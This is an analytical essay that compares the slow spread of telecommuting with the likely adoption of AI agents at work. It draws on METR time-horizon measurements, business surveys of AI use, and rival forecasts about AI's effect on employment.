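Employment data can't test the prediction that adoption lags behind capability, but telecommuting shows how long such a lag can last. Nilles's team showed in the early 1970s that telecommuting could work, yet in 2019 only 5.7% of American workers worked mainly at home. If AI agents spread as slowly, most of their effect on jobs is still decades away.

### Why telecommuting stayed rare

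In 1993 the U.S. Department of Transportation judged that telecommunications were good enough for most of the telecommuting people did at the time. It thought growth would depend more on other things, such as how sure employers could be of the benefits and how much time and effort it would take to change the way people work. Managers would have to supervise staff they couldn't see, and employees might worry about isolation and their careers. The department also considered zoning rules, taxes, insurance and union opposition.

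A person telecommutes only if the job is suitable, the worker wants to do it, the manager and the firm agree, and the home has enough space and equipment. If 80% of workers met each of five such conditions, and the conditions were independent, only 33% would meet all five.

Mokhtarian used this kind of reasoning in 1997. She estimated that about 16% of the American workforce could consider telecommuting. The rest had unsuitable jobs, unwilling managers or no equipment, or did not know it was possible. Most people preferred to telecommute only one or two days a week, and she concluded that probably no more than 2% of the workforce did so on any given day. Her figures imply that about 42% of those who could telecommute took it up.

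| Step | Share who pass it | Share of the workforce left |
|---|---|---|
| Able to consider telecommuting | 16% | 16% |
| Telecommute at all (implied) | 42% | 6.7% |
| Telecommute on a given day, at 1.5 days a week | 30% | 2% |

The department's 45% was much higher because it included people whose managers might refuse.

According to Mokhtarian, about half of the people who started telecommuting stopped within a year or so. Mokhtarian and Salomon also found that many employees wanted to telecommute but couldn't, and they called telecommuting a "preferred impossible alternative" in the title of a 1996 paper.

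### The pandemic as a trigger

In March 2020 several of these conditions changed within weeks. Managers could no longer refuse telecommuting, firms bought laptops and video software, and employees who had never considered working from home had to try it. Because the conditions multiply, moderate changes in several can have a large combined effect. The share of paid days that Americans worked at home rose from about 5% before the pandemic to 27% in March 2026. If three conditions each became 75% more common, that would be enough to explain the rise.

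Much of the change probably lasted because firms had already bought the equipment and learned how to run a meeting by video. They had also seen how well their staff worked at home, which removed much of the uncertainty that the department had described in 1993. Unlike the Los Angeles earthquake of 1994, the pandemic also affected a firm's customers and suppliers at the same time. A video meeting is much more useful when everyone else has the software and expects to use it.

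Other drawbacks of working at home recur every day. People still miss their colleagues, and some managers prefer to see their staff. This may help explain why the share of days worked at home has fallen by more than half since May 2020. The pandemic did little to change which jobs people can do from home.

### The conditions for using AI agents

AI agents also have to meet several conditions before a firm hands work over to them.

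| Condition | Telecommuting | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The job needs no physical presence | The agent can do the task |
| Reliability | The connection works all day | The agent makes few mistakes, and people can find them |
| Cost | The firm gains more than it spends on equipment | The agent costs less than a person, including the cost of checking |
| Permission | The manager agrees | The firm gives the agent access to its files, and the law lets it do the work |
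| Liability | Insurance covers accidents at home | Someone accepts responsibility for the agent's mistakes |
| Reorganization | Teams change how they meet and supervise | The firm redesigns jobs and procedures |

**Capability** is improving fastest. METR measures it by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, so the longest would reach nearly seven working weeks by November 2027.

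Individual estimates are rough. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative because a new model had reached about 12 hours. But the confidence interval for that model was 5 to 66 hours. The November figure is close to the original forecast, although METR had changed its tasks since then.

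Equal proportional increases in task length are not equally difficult for AI either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

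The measure also gives little information about work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics. Such training is harder when success is vague or takes months to become clear.

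Reliability matters because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If it had a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task, it would have an 80% chance of completing a task of about nine hours, and a 99% chance only for a task of about 23 minutes.

METR does not publish horizons for 99% success. According to its notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon does. If so, the 23 minutes in the example would become an eight-hour day in about 16 months. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Tawil cites, found that nearly two years of rapid progress in capability had brought only modest gains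 in reliability. Forecasts of adoption depend more on how fast reliability improves than on the exact length of the 50% horizon.

Agents seem to do much worse in everyday use than on METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are uncertain because METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons directly, but extrapolation errors seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Real work is messier than a test, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when judges assess the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

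**Cost** includes the time people spend checking. Tawil points out that even if a model is right 99% of the time, someone may still have to check all its work, because one invented court case can ruin a legal brief. But leading American lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour, so a law firm could pay for a lot of computing and checking and still save money.

**Permission, liability and reorganization** depend less on the technology. Tawil describes licensing rules that restrict which tasks AI may do in medicine, law and finance, and companies whose data sits in dozens of old, incompatible systems. It is often unclear who has to pay when an agent makes an expensive mistake. Agents also create new security risks, which gives firms a reason to limit the agents' access.

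A made-up example shows how these conditions combine. Suppose agents can do half of the hours worked in an industry, and they are reliable enough for 60% of those hours. They are cheaper than people for 80% of the hours they can do reliably, and the law and insurers allow them to work 70% of those. If firms have reorganized enough to hand over a fifth of the hours that meet all these conditions, the automated share is 3.4%. If agents could do every task, that share would only double to 6.7%. If firms instead reorganized enough to hand over four-fifths, it would quadruple from 3.4% to 13.4%.

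The conditions affect one another more than the example allows. A more capable agent usually makes fewer mistakes, needs less checking, and gives the firm more reason to reorganize. Greater capability can therefore raise the automated share by more than the multiplication suggests.

### How much firms use AI

The Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks. The share that had recently used AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Bureau figures charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms use AI more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculated an average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 28% for those with fewer than 100.

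Other sources give higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in the payments company Ramp's index paid for AI in September 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69% of firms used AI.

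| Source | What it counts | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, from FRED Blog | Payments to AI companies | Over 50% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Active use, according to executives | 69% |

Estimates of AI use, like counts of telecommuters, depend on the definition and the sample. The share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10% to about 18% when the Census Bureau began asking about any business function instead of only "producing goods or services". The Bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026, because of an executive order, and the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence", so results from before and after that date may not be comparable. Ramp's index leaves out free tools and AI features in other software, so it could miss some users.

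None of these figures measures how much work AI does. A firm where one person uses a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed a whole department's work to AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

To judge substitution, we need to know whether people delegate work to AI or use it as an assistant. *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, from The Culled Criterion, reports a Census Bureau study which found that about two-thirds of firms with AI mainly used it to help people with their tasks, and that the effects on staff numbers were small. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that when the bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease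 and 95.7% no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. But firms may not count people they would otherwise have hired, and that survey ended in February 2026.

Anthropic has delegated far more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites the company's own estimate that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Over a similar period, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by coding agent use went from using about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000. These companies have skilled staff, face few licensing rules and build their own agents, so they meet most of the conditions that other firms don't.

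So far, adoption lags behind capability in most of the economy. The share of businesses using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points in about 11 months, during which a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown about eightfold. If adoption keeps rising at the same pace, half of American businesses will use AI by late 2029. But Anthropic's example suggests that a firm can adopt AI much faster when it faces few obstacles.

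### Why agents could spread faster than telecommuting

Telecommuting took years to have its full effect on travel because people had to move house or change jobs. AI agents need data centres and electricity, but a firm that rents agents over the internet does not have to build anything itself. Once it has adapted an agent to one office, it can often use the same agent in others.

Firms also have a stronger reason to adopt agents than they had to allow telecommuting. Telecommuting saved employees time and left other drivers an emptier road, but employers could not be sure of gaining anything. With agents, employers keep the savings and also decide whether to adopt the technology, whereas many employees who wanted to telecommute needed permission from a reluctant manager. Employees may resist agents that threaten their jobs, but they usually have less power to block them than managers had to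 block telecommuting.

Competition adds to the pressure on older firms because, as Tawil notes, firms built around AI from the start could take their customers. A new accounting firm, for example, has no old procedures to redesign, so it can skip much of the reorganization that delays its rivals. But it still has to satisfy regulators and win clients' trust.

AI may also speed up its own development, which telecommuting never could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. However, Anthropic removed most of the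 evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Faster research need not lead to runaway progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop with three steps: better models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The loop may weaken at the second step because experiments also require computing power, and extra AI researchers are of little use if they have to wait for chips. Davidson thinks that the doubling of speed rules out the strongest version of this objection, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

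Even a very fast loop would directly change only some of the conditions. It would make agents more capable, and probably cheaper and more reliable. Courts and legislatures would still take time to decide who is liable for agents' mistakes. Firms would also need time to reorganize, as factories did when they adopted electric motors. Even reliability may come slowly. According to Tawil, reliable self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop.

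### Rival forecasts

Tawil sorts the main views into three groups. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar work within roughly a decade. The "patient" expect AI to replace and complement work gradually over several decades, because of limits on capability, reliability and adoption. The "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities for people than it removes. The excited disagree about how fast AI will improve, so they mainly forecast the net effect, not the speed.

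Some of the patient group's evidence is already out of date. In April 2026 Tawil cited the best agent's score of 4.17% on the Remote Labor Index as an important sign of AI's limits. By November the best score was about ten times as high. The arguments about law and reorganization have held up better because they don't depend on how agents perform in tests.

Patel's views have changed too. Tawil's paper cites Patel's argument that AI can't learn on the job as people do, which supports the patient view. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

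The argument relies on a comparison with mathematics, where AI went from failing school competitions to solving famous problems in about two years. Patel thinks AI research is even better suited to this kind of progress, because companies can test thousands of methods and care mainly about whether they work. But if good research also depends on choosing the right question, METR's results on judgement are a reason to doubt this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still rejects the idea that today's models could automate all white-collar work, because they lack basic learning abilities.

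Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation to take longer, giving a median date of 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026). Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep accelerating research with a fixed supply of chips.

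| Who | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation by 2040 (median) |
| Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative effects over decades |
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | AI cuts employment at their own firms by 0.7% over three years |

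Academic economists are closer to the executives. Tawil quotes a recent survey in which they expected AI to improve significantly by 2030 but did not expect "dramatically different economic outcomes". Employees are more optimistic than executives, and expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years. Executives know their own plans, but in early 2026 few of them had seen agents as capable as those of that autumn. Amodei knows the technology well but has a commercial interest in it.

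These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Patel forecasts what AI will be able to do, while the executives forecast what their firms will do with it. Some forecasters of telecommuting went wrong by confusing the two. Even if Patel is right about 2030, most offices could still employ nearly as many people that year as they do now. But the gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for would probably close much faster than it did for telecommuting, because an AI as good as the best experts could also check its own work and help firms reorganize, and firms that waited would be paying more than their competitors.
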